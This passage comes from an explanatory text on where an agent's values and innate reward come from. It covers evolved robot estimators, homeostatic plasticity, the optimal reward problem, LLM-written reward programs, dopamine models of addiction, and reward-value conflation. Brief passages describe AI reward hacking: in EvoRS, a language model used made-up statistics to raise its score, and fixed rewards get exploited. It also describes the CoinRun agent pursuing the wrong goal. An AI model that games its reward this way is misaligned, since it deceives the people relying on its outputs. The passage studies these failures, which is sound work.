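Another experiment showed how fragile the link between the value module and behaviour was. Rohde and Di Paolo started with robots that were already good at finding lights and evolved an estimator of their success. In some runs they froze the steering, and in others they let it keep evolving. The robots with frozen steering were better on average at both estimating and finding lights. Rohde and Di Paolo had expected the opposite, since evolving steering could change to make success easier to estimate, but good solutions repeatedly broke down in those runs.

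In a further variation, the estimator neuron could send signals to the rest of the network. Some of the resulting robots could not find lights properly without it. But the neuron was only passing on an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal, which helped the robot turn left when the light moved out of that sensor's range. A scientist who recorded from this neuron and then disabled it would find that its activity tracked success and that the robot needed it to find lights properly, but neither finding would show that it was a value system. The case for dopamine is stronger, because the blocking experiment showed that artificial bursts can cause learning.

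### Reporting success and guiding learning

From these results, Rohde and Di Paolo conclude that an "embodied value system" is a contradiction in terms. If a module's signal gets its meaning from the agent's behaviour, using the signal to change that behaviour destroys the meaning. Otherwise, the meaning must have been set in advance, and the module cannot generate new values. They accept that a module whose signal has a preset meaning can work in a robot with a narrow range of behaviour, but doubt that living organisms work this way.

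The experiment does not support such a general conclusion. Evolution selected the estimator for reporting on the robot's own way of moving. How it would have scored a different way of moving, such as a wide circle, did not affect any robot's fitness, so there was no selection for getting those scores right. Rohde and Di Paolo acknowledge that their task neither involved nor required adaptation during a robot's lifetime. Their result proves that a signal can track success closely and still train a robot badly, but it leaves open whether a signal that evolved for training would drift. If Rohde and Di Paolo had selected robots by how well the robots found lights after training on their own estimates, an estimator that taught wide circles would have died out. Other researchers have evolved evaluations to guide learning.

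Whether a module drifts also depends on what it responds to. Suppose the robot had a heat sensor that responded only right next to the lamp. A robot circling far away would get 0.8 from the evolved estimator but nothing from the heat sensor. It could get the heat signal only by going to the lamp, however it changed its movements. The conductivity sensors of the Darwin robots worked in much the same way, because they responded only to contact with a block. A value module can therefore be part of a body and still guide learning, as long as the behaviour it trains can't break the link between the module's input and success.

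The evolved estimator has more in common with an adaptive critic's value function, which is also correct only for the current policy. An actor trained on a frozen critic could go wrong in the same way as this robot. Normally, innate reward keeps correcting the critic. Suppose a critic starts with a value of 0.8 for having the light on the left only, and the robot gets a reward of 1 from its heat sensor at the lamp. With γ at 0.9, each step of a wide circle produces a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. The value of circling falls towards zero, so the robot no longer has a reason to circle. Rohde and Di Paolo's robot received no reward during training that could have corrected its estimate.

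Rohde and Di Paolo's concern about preset meanings is harder to answer. The heat sensor's signal would keep its meaning if the robot's behaviour changed, but not if the sensor jammed or someone replaced the lamp with one that stayed cool. The rest of the robot would follow the faulty signal because it has no other standard. Rohde and Di Paolo stress that living bodies change all the time, so such faults seem inevitable. Animals can partly correct for a misleading taste, such as saccharin's, because they also get signals from digestion. A robot could likewise check several value signals against one another.

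A robot with a value module can gain new values, as Darwin V did when it came to value the sight of blocks. But it did so through its innate response to taste, so a faulty taste sensor would also have distorted what it learned to value.

### Stability instead of a score

Barandiaran (2004), in *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems*, a master's dissertation that Di Paolo supervised, proposes a value system without a dedicated module. The idea draws on a process in real neurons called homeostatic plasticity. A neuron that fires too little strengthens its incoming connections, and one that fires too much weakens them. Di Paolo had already built this into a simulated robot, using the rule

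weight change = p × η × sending activity × receiving activity

Here η is the learning rate, and p depends on the state of the receiving neuron. While the neuron stays within a set range, p is 0 and its incoming connections don't change. p is negative above the range and positive below it. Suppose a neuron is too active, with p at −0.5 and η at 0.5. If its activity is 0.9 and the sending neuron's activity is 0.8, the connection between them weakens by 0.18. If the connection is excitatory, this reduces the receiving neuron's activity, and the changes continue until it is back in its range.

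This is the value-gated learning rule with p in place of V, except that each neuron has its own p, which depends only on that neuron's activity. If an event pushes some neurons out of their range, their connections change, and so does the robot's behaviour. The changes stop when the robot's behaviour keeps its neurons within that range. Di Paolo's robot, which had evolved to approach lights, adapted this way when he inverted its visual field, a problem it had never met during evolution.

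A robot could starve while all its neurons stayed within their ranges, so neural stability is not good for the robot in itself. Evolution or a designer has to wire the robot so that harmful events disturb its neurons and useful behaviour stabilises them. The rule removes the central score but still depends on an innate standard, which is now built into the neurons' ranges and their connections to the sensors.

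### The foraging robot

Barandiaran tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to eat to keep going. It started with its maximum of 100 units of energy and lost one per unit of time. There were two foods, A and B. One added five units of energy per unit of time while the robot was on it, and the other was poisonous and removed five. The robot could smell each food from a distance but could taste its quality only on contact. The taste sensor gave 1 for good food and −1 for poison, and the network had no built-in rule about which was better. Fitness was the robot's average energy over its lifetime, so evolution did not select for any particular way of finding food.

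In the first experiment, each food was either good or poisonous for a whole trial, but this could change between trials. Barandiaran analysed a robot, evolved over 3,000 generations, that always went to food A first. If A was good, it kept returning to A. If A was poisonous, it came to prefer B after a period of confusion. Its connections developed in much the same way in both cases until it first reached A, after about 300 time steps, and then diverged. Barandiaran then put the connections that had developed when A was good into a robot for which A was poisonous. This robot kept approaching A, backing away and approaching again until the food ran out, so its preference was stored in its connections.

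The robot had learned what to eat without a value module from its designer, but when Barandiaran analysed its network, he found that one neuron did a similar job. This neuron received the taste signal and also drove one of the wheels, so it was not separate from behaviour. The first tastes of food pushed it out of its stable range, which triggered the changes in its connections. When Barandiaran cut its taste signal, the robot no longer adapted in either condition, and he interprets the neuron as a value system. However, the designer had supplied a sensor that distinguished food from poison perfectly, and the robot seemed to recoil from poison innately. The simulation shows that evolution can build evaluation into the controller itself, but not that a robot can learn what is good for it without any innate evaluation.

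The robot also could not change its preference if the foods swapped quality after the early period. Barandiaran attributes this partly to the learning rule, which pushed connections to their maximum or minimum strength and left them there. In longer tests, the robot's food choices deteriorated after about 15,000 time steps, far beyond the length of its trials during evolution.

In a second experiment, the foods swapped quality midway through each trial, so that robots would have to readapt. Evolution produced a robot that coped with any number of swaps, but it behaved just as well when Barandiaran switched off all changes to its connections, so it wasn't learning. The robot approached both foods. The taste of good food set off a back-and-forth movement that kept it there, while the taste of poison had almost no effect, so the robot passed through and went on to the other food. Under Barandiaran's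 definition, the taste of good food is a value signal here too, although it guided behaviour directly and produced no learning.

Many of the evolutionary runs ended with robots like this one. A fairer test would need a task in which robots that taste everything do badly, and Barandiaran found such a task hard to design. If the conditions were too harsh, robots could not explore enough to evolve any adaptive behaviour, and if they were too mild, selection did not favour robots that learned over those that didn't. He did not compare homeostatic plasticity with a conventional value system on the same task, so the results can't show which works better.

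Barandiaran also had trouble getting the robots to keep their neurons stable. He made them lose energy whenever their neurons left the stable range. A small loss had little effect on evolution. When the loss was large, the robots stood still, which kept their neurons stable but brought them no food.

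## Where does innate reward come from?

Barandiaran's robots had no value module, but their learning still depended on neural ranges and wiring that they had not learned. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that any animal that learns from evaluation must depend on something unlearned. They define a "motivation system" as whatever mechanism an animal uses to evaluate how its actions affect its reproductive fitness. If an animal improves its behaviour by learning, a motivation system must guide the changes. The animal may have learned that system too, but then another one must have guided that learning, and so on. They conclude that, to avoid an infinite regress, "at least one such system cannot be learned".

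### What the regress argument shows

In an actor-critic agent, the critic trains the actor and innate reward trains the critic. Nothing trains the innate reward during the agent's lifetime. If an engineer replaces the reward rule with a network trained on people's ratings, the reward depends on the raters' tastes, which come partly from learning and partly from evolution.

If two evaluators train each other to avoid the regress, they still depend on something unlearned. Suppose one gives a state a score of 0.8, the other gives it 0.2, and at every step each moves a quarter of the way towards the other. Both scores approach 0.5, whatever the state is like. This result depends only on the starting scores and the adjustment rule, neither of which the evaluators learned. It is also a poor standard, because nothing connects it to the agent's success.

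The argument shows only that an agent that learns from evaluation needs some unlearned standard. The standard doesn't have to be a separate module. Batali and Grundy themselves describe the motivation systems of real animals as highly distributed, with parts in the senses, the nervous system and the chemistry of the body. The standard can also be very simple. The charging robot's only innate reward is 1 for contact with the charger, and from this it can learn a value for every corridor in the building. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the standard favours what is good for the animal.

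It also applies only to learning from evaluation. A robot can learn to predict its next sensor reading without any reward, because it can compare its prediction with the actual reading. It can learn to copy a person's movements in much the same way, with the person's example as the correct answer. Both kinds of learning follow an unlearned rule to reduce error, but the error measures accuracy, not how good an outcome is. A robot that can perfectly predict what happens when it drives off the top of a staircase still has no reason to stop. A robot that copies a careful person may stop, but only because the person already judged the fall to be bad.

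Natural selection explains how the unlearned standard in animals came to be any good, a question the regress argument leaves open. An animal whose motivation system favours harmful actions will tend to perform them, so it is less likely to pass on the genes for that system.

*Learning and evolution* points out, however, that evolution gets only a single number for each individual, such as its count of offspring. The individual gets a huge amount of information through its senses during its life, but this shows only very indirectly how well it is doing. Evolution may be able to solve this problem by producing animals that turn sensory information into their own reinforcement signals.

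### Agents that inherit an evaluator

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated the evolution of innate reward. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network scored the agent's situation and stayed the same for life. The action network chose what to do and changed as the agent learned. The agent became more likely to repeat an action if the score rose afterward, and less likely if it fell. Nobody specified which situations deserved a high score. Agents with useful evaluation networks tended to live longer and have more offspring, so those networks spread. Populations with both evolution and learning survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of them.

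Ackley and Littman's evaluation network works like the value function of an adaptive critic, and changes in its score work like changes in the critic's prediction. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore describe the design as evolving secondary reward directly. The agents inherited a finished value function, with no primary reward to correct it. Rohde and Di Paolo's frozen estimator also lacked this correction, but Ackley and Littman's evaluators had evolved to train agents, not just to assess them.

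Batali and Grundy thought the task in this simulation was fairly easy for the evaluator, because its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined who died and who reproduced. They designed a harder test using worlds with 16 states and four actions, where each state added −1, 0 or 1 to the agent's fitness. The agent saw only the number of its state, as four binary digits, and never learned how a state affected its fitness. An inherited evaluation network scored each new state. A score above 0.5 made the agent more likely to repeat the action that led there, and a lower score made it less likely. Each generation had 60 agents. Fitter agents had more offspring, who inherited the weights their parents were born with, plus random mutations, but nothing their parents had learned.

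The three worlds differed in how actions led from state to state. The table gives the average fitness per action after 200 generations. An epoch is one visit to each of the 16 states.

| World | No learning | 100 epochs of learning | 500 epochs of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. With an inherited evaluator, evolution only has to find which states are good, and each agent then learns which actions lead to them. This helps if these two problems are easier to solve than the whole. In count-flip, a good rule for choosing actions is simple enough to evolve directly. The mistakes an agent makes while learning also reduce its fitness.

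### Evaluators that are wrong in useful ways

Even in small-world, the evolved evaluators correlated with fitness at only about 0.7. Batali and Grundy examined one agent whose evaluator gave high scores to all four states that add 1 to fitness and low scores to all four that subtract 1. But it also gave high scores to three states that add nothing, numbers 2, 10 and 14.

This mistake could help the agent. From state 12, an agent can reach state 13, which is harmful, or states 14 and 15, which are neutral. An evaluator that approved only of the beneficial states would discourage every action from state 12 equally, so the agent would not learn to avoid state 13. Because the evolved evaluator approved of state 14, the agent learned to go there. With one exception, it approved of even-numbered states and disapproved of odd-numbered ones. This simple rule works fairly well in small-world, where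 no even state is harmful and no odd state is beneficial.

The distortion also led the agent to settle for the neutral state 10 when it could have reached the beneficial state 8 from state 7, because its evaluator scored both equally. Batali and Grundy conclude that a distorted evaluator has advantages over an accurate one. Their examples make this plausible, but they did not test the same agents with an accurate evaluator. Part of the distortion's benefit probably comes from the yes-or-no learning signal. With a graded signal, an accurate evaluator could have steered the agent away from state 13 without overrating state 14.

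Inherited values and inherited behaviour can also substitute for each other. Batali and Grundy repeated some simulations with agents whose behaviour network started with random weights, so they had to learn all their behaviour. In one design, these agents evolved more accurate evaluators than the original agents had, because they could not inherit good behaviour. When agents could inherit good behaviour, it gradually replaced what earlier generations had to learn. In one long simulation in small-world, generation 400 did better before any learning than generation 20 did after 100 epochs of learning.

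This is an example of the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. *Learning and Evolution* (Niv, 1998) presents it as part of the puzzle of why evolution has consistently favoured the ability to learn even though animals do not pass on what they learn. In these simulations, the evaluator first made learning useful. Selection then favoured agents born closer to the right behaviour, because they spent less time making mistakes, and over generations agents had less left to learn.

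Another design combined prediction with evaluation. Each agent had a model network that learned, without reward, to predict the next state by comparing its predictions with the state that actually followed. To choose an action, the agent scored each predicted state with its inherited evaluator and took the action with the best score. Evolution also distorted the predictions. One agent's model almost always predicted 1 for the first binary digit of the next state, so it confused state 0 with state 8, state 1 with state 9, and so on. In small-world, both states in each pair have the same effect on fitness, so the confusion did little harm and halved the number of states the evaluator had to score. Over the generations, the predictions became slightly less accurate while the agents became fitter.

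### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues turned the question of where reward comes from into a search problem. It starts with a particular learning agent, a set of environments it might be born into, a set of candidate reward functions and a measure of fitness. The agent lives out a lifetime in an environment, learning from one candidate reward, and the measure of fitness then scores the whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is

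r* = the candidate r with the highest average of F(h)

Here h is the history of a lifetime in which the agent learned from r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the average is over environments and chance events. The agent never receives F and tries only to collect r.

The obvious candidate is a reward that directly copies fitness, so that an agent whose fitness comes from eating is rewarded each time it eats. Singh and colleagues call this a fitness-based reward. The optimal reward is by definition the best of the candidates, including this one, so it can never do worse than the fitness-based reward. The experiments test whether another reward does better, and why.

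In one experiment, the agent lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, but these corners differ between lifetimes. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

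Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. This one produced the highest fitness:

| Agent's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the important difference is between the first two rows. A hungry agent receives 0.04 less reward per step when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on its fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst.

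With a fitness-based reward, an agent could eventually learn the value of water, because drinking makes it possible to eat. But it must first happen to drink, find the food and eat before its thirst returns. If an agent still wandering at random takes 50 steps to reach the food, the chance that it is not yet thirsty is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately, so the agent can learn to drink without waiting for this rare success.

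The penalty must also be small. Suppose a trip from the water to the food and back brings three meals but leaves the agent thirsty for five steps. Each meal is worth 0.51 more than staying hungry, so the meals add 1.53, while a penalty of 0.04 per thirsty step subtracts 0.2. If the penalty were 0.4, the thirst would subtract 2, and the agent would do better to stay beside the water. Some reward functions in the experiment kept agents free of thirst much longer, but those agents ate too little.

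The optimal reward captured the fact that thirst interferes with eating, which was true in every lifetime. Each agent still had to learn where the food and water were, and stored this as learned value. Singh and colleagues propose that, in general, innate reward reflects regularities across environments and learned value reflects the details of one environment.

### Why the best reward depends on the learner

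With unlimited time, a suitable learning method and a stable world, an agent could learn good behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward. The thirst penalty helps because the agent's life is short. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues also studied an agent that could not learn good behaviour from a fitness-based reward, however long it lived.

The agent, drawn as a bird, forages for worms in three corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird builds a model of its world from experience and always takes the best action according to that model. But it wrongly assumes that its present position is all it needs to know, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. The model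 therefore keeps predicting food where the bird last found it, even though the next worm is always in another corridor.

To the reward for eating, the researchers added a second term that rewards the bird for doing something it has not done recently:

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0 if that was one step ago, 0.5 if it was two steps ago, and close to 1 if it was long ago. The table shows how many worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 lifetimes.

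| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The fitness-based reward was much worse than no reward, because the bird followed its mistaken model and got stuck. The best reward gave more weight to variety than to food, which kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor. The model was still mistaken, but the mistake did far less harm. A bird that remembered the corridors it had checked would need less reward for variety, or none.

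Engineers can help a slow learner more safely with shaping rewards, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. The designer gives each state a score, and the shaping reward is calculated from the change in score as the agent moves between states. The scores cancel out over time, as the predictions do in a sum of TD errors, so shaping rewards can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. For the same reason, they would not help the bird, which needed a reward that would change its behaviour permanently because the best policy according to its model was a bad one.

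In a third experiment, food appeared only inside closed boxes, and in one version the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward for that version penalized hunger slightly less while a box was half open. The agent therefore spent its early life opening boxes, apparently in play, and was ready when the food arrived.

Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates rewards for play and exploration from rewards for food or sex, because all of them help an animal reproduce, some more directly than others. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who similarly concluded that people who fully understood the causes and statistics of their world would do best if they wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. Nobody has that understanding, so natural selection favors people who also want intermediate things such as food and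 sex, though these wants can do harm when circumstances change.

The experiments show that a good innate reward can differ greatly from fitness, but they do not show that natural selection would find it. The researchers tried thousands of reward functions, or sampled them systematically, after choosing which features a reward could depend on. If they had left out thirst, the search could not have found a reward that depends on it.

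Later work made the search more efficient. In 2020, Zeyu Zheng and colleagues replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that produced the reward. They calculated how small changes to the network would affect an agent's learning, and therefore its total score over a lifetime, then adjusted the network to raise that score. In one task, the agent could collect several kinds of object whose value varied between lifetimes. The network learned to reward the agent for trying the promising kinds early and then keeping to the best. Agents that used a different learning algorithm could also learn from the same network.

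### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

In the optimal reward problem, the researcher defines fitness and compares reward functions by their scores. Natural evolution has no such scoring, and *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) leaves it out too. Its simulated agents live together in a walled area, where they gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and by staying alive. Agents are more likely to die when they are old or low on energy, and more likely to have a child when they have plenty of energy. A reward function spreads if the agents that carry it leave more descendants.

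Each agent's reward at every step is

reward = w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × force of movement

A child inherits its parent's two weights with small random changes and occasionally a large one. It doesn't inherit behaviour, so each child starts with a random policy and learns by proximal policy optimisation. Both weights started near 0, and the simulation ran for 300 to 400 generations.

The weight for food became positive in all five runs, usually rising above 4. The researchers expected the weight for movement to become negative and act like fatigue, because moving uses energy. It became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two. They suggest that a reward for movement helps newborns, which would otherwise have nothing to learn from until they first ate. The same reward can make an experienced agent waste energy.

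A movement reward can far outweigh the reward for food. With a movement weight of 1 and a typical force of 75, an agent earns 0.75 per step from moving. If it eats once every 500 steps, it earns 375 from moving for every 5 or so from food. Such agents might survive largely because constant movement brings them into contact with food. Quite different innate rewards can therefore evolve in the same world, as long as each keeps enough agents alive.

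The environment also affected which rewards evolved. In a smaller area with plentiful food, the food weight rarely became large and the movement weight showed no clear trend. Agents could survive there whatever they found rewarding, so selection was weak. When the food supply kept moving from corner to corner, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs, although survival was about as hard as in the original area. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that agents had to rely more on learning when food moved around, which favoured rewards that encouraged saving energy. When they added poor or poisonous food, the rewards for it were less stable than the reward for normal food.

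### Reward programs written by language models

Kanagawa and Doya fixed the form of their agents' reward, so only two numbers could evolve. Some recent systems search through complete reward programs, with language models writing the changes. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) keeps a population of such programs, each paired with a policy trained on it, and tests the method in a card-playing environment and three simulated physical tasks, including one with a two-legged runner called Cheetah.

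In each generation, the system scores every policy on every reward program. A program survives only if its own policy scores higher on it than every other policy and random behaviour. For example, if the policy for a program that rewards running is also the best at jumping, the program that rewards jumping does not survive. A language model called the Planner then chooses parents from the survivors and describes what kind of new reward to try, and another called the Mutator writes the code. In one case the Planner's description was "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop", and Cheetah learned to run backwards.

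The researchers compared this with one version without a Planner and another that wrote each new reward without reference to earlier ones. They measured diversity by how differently the policies scored across the population's rewards.

| | Habitats | Without the Planner | Rewards written independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diversity | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Final skill at own reward | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
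| Wins on new card tasks | 62% | 53% | 47% |

The last row is the best evidence that the evolved rewards were useful, because all the methods were tested on the same new card tasks, whereas each method measures diversity with its own rewards. For this test, the researchers froze 15 policies from each method and trained a controller for 10,000 episodes to switch among them. The wins are against policies trained from scratch on each task for twice as long.

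Habitats selects rewards that are learnable and different enough that no other policy does better on them. They don't have to help an agent survive or do a particular job. Much else about the rewards comes from the language models, which can draw on human ideas about which movements or card patterns might be interesting. In the card environment, changing from Gemini 3.5 Flash to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon increased final diversity by 62 per cent.

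*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the reward while the agent is still learning from it. The agent is a language model that learns to write and to play characters in stories. Other methods score answers against written criteria, which may be fixed or change during training. EvoRS can also change how it turns each judgement into a number and how it combines the numbers. For example, it can add a penalty for made-up statistics if the model has learned to use them to raise its score. Every five training steps, a designer program checks recent answers and their rewards for weaknesses in the reward and proposes several repairs. The system then scores the same answers with the old and new versions of the reward, and keeps the old one unless a repair is clearly better.

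EvoRS raised the role-playing score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 60.9 to 65.7, while four other methods lowered it to between 58.6 and 60.0. EvoRS also raised the model's writing score from 54.9 to 57.0, only slightly more than the other methods, which raised it to between 56.2 and 56.5.

Li and colleagues also used the final reward system from one run, unchanged, to train a new model from the beginning. That model scored 60.6 on role-playing, slightly worse than with no training. One possible reason is that the final system suited the answers of a trained model better than those of a model just starting training. This would fit the experiments on optimal reward, where the best reward depended on the learner's limits. Another is that when the reward is fixed, however good it is, a model has all of training to find the reward's weaknesses.

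The regress argument still applies when a reward changes during training, even though that reward is not innate for the run as a whole. EvoRS learns which repairs have worked before and can rewrite its criteria. But it doesn't train the language model that applies those criteria, and the researchers supply its rules for comparing an old reward with a new one.

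## Can learned values depart from innate reward?

A critic's values are forecasts of innate reward, and they can be wrong for several reasons. A value may be out of date because the world has changed. The agent may apply a value in a new situation where it doesn't hold. Something may corrupt the error signal that trains the critic. Or a designer may treat value as reward, so that the agent earns reward for being on the way to a goal even if it never reaches it.

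### Old values and new situations

In the A-B-C example, state A kept its value of 0.81 after the food became worthless, for as long as the agent stayed off the path. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) illustrates the same problem with rats that press a lever for cheese. If experimenters make the rats associate cheese with nausea, a rat with little training stops pressing, but one with long training continues. The usual explanation is that the first rat works out what the lever leads to, while the second relies on a stored value for pressing, which the nausea has not yet changed.

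A value can also be wrong even though the reward has not changed. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one mattered.

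More experience corrects both kinds of error if the innate reward still works and the agent keeps visiting the situations it has misjudged. But an agent that wrongly expects a bad outcome may avoid the situation and so never learn that it was wrong.

### A reward signal that prediction can't cancel

More experience makes things worse if the error signal itself is corrupt. In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that addictive drugs work this way. Cocaine raises dopamine levels chemically, whether or not the animal expected the dose. If dopamine carries the TD error, the drug adds a part to the error that no prediction can cancel. Redish handles delays slightly differently, but in the notation of the adaptive critic his rule is

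δ(t) = max[ r(t) + γP(t) − P(t−1) + D, D ]

D is the dopamine surge from the drug, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities in the brackets. For natural rewards, D is 0 and the ordinary TD error applies. For drugs, the error cannot fall below D.

Suppose the path through A, B and C leads to a drug with an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The value of C soon reaches 1, as it did with food. The ordinary error is now 0, but δ is still 0.1, so the value rises to 1.05. On the next dose the ordinary error is −0.05. Adding D gives 0.05, but the rule raises this to 0.1, so the value rises by another 0.05. The value of C reaches 2 after 20 such doses and 6 after 100, and the increase spreads back to B and A. The agent values an alternative worth 3 above the drug for the first 40 doses and below it from then on, although the drug's ordinary reward is still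 only 1.

This result depends on the "max". Without it, the value of C would settle at 1.1, where an ordinary error of −0.1 cancels D, and the drug would have the same effect as a slightly larger reward.

In Redish's simulations, agents became more likely to choose the drug the more often they had taken it, with no change in their sensitivity to dopamine. Raising the drug's cost made them choose it less, but the drop was only about half as steep as for natural rewards. They also still responded to alternatives, and Redish suggested that this may be why vouchers for staying off drugs help some people. Redish predicted that vouchers work best early in the change from casual use to addiction.

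### Testing the addiction model

The model predicts that an experienced animal should have two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug, whereas with food the second burst disappears. Researchers have since observed both bursts with cocaine, although in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the ventral striatum.

Drugs should also fail to produce blocking, because the error is at least D even when a cue already predicts the dose. In 2007 Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine and did find blocking. In 2014 Jaffe and colleagues found blocking in most rats that received nicotine, but not in those that responded to nicotine most strongly, even though these rats showed normal blocking with food. Redish takes this as a sign that the model describes the minority of animals that become addicted, and that most animals take enough of a drug to maintain a certain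 level in the body. This is a reasonable reading, but it means giving up the original claim that every dose has this effect.

The model also predicts that the value of a drug should rise with every dose, even one smaller than expected. In 2010 Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that provided equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The remaining lever should have kept gaining value, but the results did not fit this prediction. They suggest that rats can be disappointed by a drug much as they can by food.

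Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, tested the central prediction directly by comparing how the same dopamine neurons respond to cues for a drug and for a natural reward. Their rats learned that one tone came before sugar water, another came with an infusion of remifentanil, a short-acting opioid, and a third led to nothing. On average, the 21 neurons compared responded equally to the sugar and drug tones, even though the rats would work harder for the drug. But neurons in these rats responded more strongly to the sugar tone, and even to the tone that led to nothing, than neurons in rats that had never had the drug.

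In a second experiment, one cue signalled water and another signalled water plus the drug. The neurons responded slightly more to the drug cue, but so did neurons in rats that got salt solution in place of the drug, so the drug can't explain the difference. Lehmann and colleagues propose that opioids make dopamine neurons respond more strongly to cues in general. A small sample of neurons could miss a modest preference for drug cues, or one that only a minority of animals develop, but it seems less likely to miss a value that grows with every dose.

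### Later versions of the model

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value really grows without bound. He tried multiplying all rewards and drug surges by a factor that shrinks by 1 per cent with each dose. In the example above, D could then add no more than 5 to the value of C, however many doses the agent took.

*A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) makes the limit part of how the brain evaluates rewards. The model measures every reward against a baseline, which includes the agent's average reward so far. Long drug use pushes the baseline above this average, and natural rewards slowly bring it back. The model subtracts the baseline from the error, so once the baseline reaches D, a predicted dose produces no error. Value then stops growing, and cocaine can show blocking. Unlike in Redish's original model, drug use also lowers the value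 of natural rewards, which fits evidence that people addicted to cocaine respond less to money.

Neither version explains why people keep taking a drug that they say they don't want. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, suggest that the brain evaluates actions at several levels, from abstract plans down to detailed movements, and that each level learns partly from the one above. The drug adds a fixed amount, D, to the value passed down at each step. Suppose there are five levels, D is 2 and the top level values the drug at 10. The lower levels then value it at 12, 14, 16 and 18. If a punishment of 16 now follows the drug, its value falls to −6 at the top level and 2 at the lowest. The person can correctly judge that taking the drug is a mistake while the habit of taking it still has a positive value.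 Food adds no D, so every level gives it the same value.

Gambling is a problem for any model that depends on D, because a slot machine doesn't put a drug into the brain. *Disordered gambling* makes this objection to Redish's model. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* suggests that unpredictable rewards have a similar effect to D because they keep producing errors. But in an ordinary TD learner these errors cancel out. If a machine pays 1 half the time, its value settles around 0.5. Wins then produce errors of 0.5, and losses produce errors of −0.5. If the brain learned less from losses than from wins, the value would settle too high, but it would still be finite. For example, it would settle around 0.8 if the learning rate for losses were a quarter of the rate for wins.

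Redish and colleagues offered a different explanation for gambling in 2007. In their model, a win raises the value of the situation, but a loss can lead the agent to decide that it was in a different kind of situation. The original value then doesn't change, as when gamblers explain away a bad night. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) proposed that many different faults in decision-making can produce addiction. On this view, a corrupted error signal is only one possible cause, which fits the mixed results better than the 2004 model does.

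### Paying an agent for being close

In Redish's model, the drug corrupts the training of the critic. A designer can cause a similar problem by putting value into the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small amount of this can ruin an agent's behaviour.

They compare the true reward r, which expresses what a person wants for its own sake, with a proxy r̂, which is the reward the agent actually receives. V\* is the value function of the best policy under the true reward. The proxy conflates reward and value if there are numbers c, k and β, with c above 0 and β above 0 and at most 1, such that

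c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

β is the degree of conflation. If it is 1, the agent's reward is simply the value function. The numbers c and k stretch and shift the proxy, which does not affect which policy is best.

Their example has three states. In the common state, an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability on each step, say 0.01. It then reaches an intermediate state, where it can stay or move on to the goal. From the goal it always returns to the common state. The true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state and a large number, M, at the goal. The agent should maximise its average reward per step, without discounting. The value of a state is the total by which future rewards exceed that average if the agent starts there. The table uses M = 20 and shifts the values so that the common state has a value of 0.

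| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

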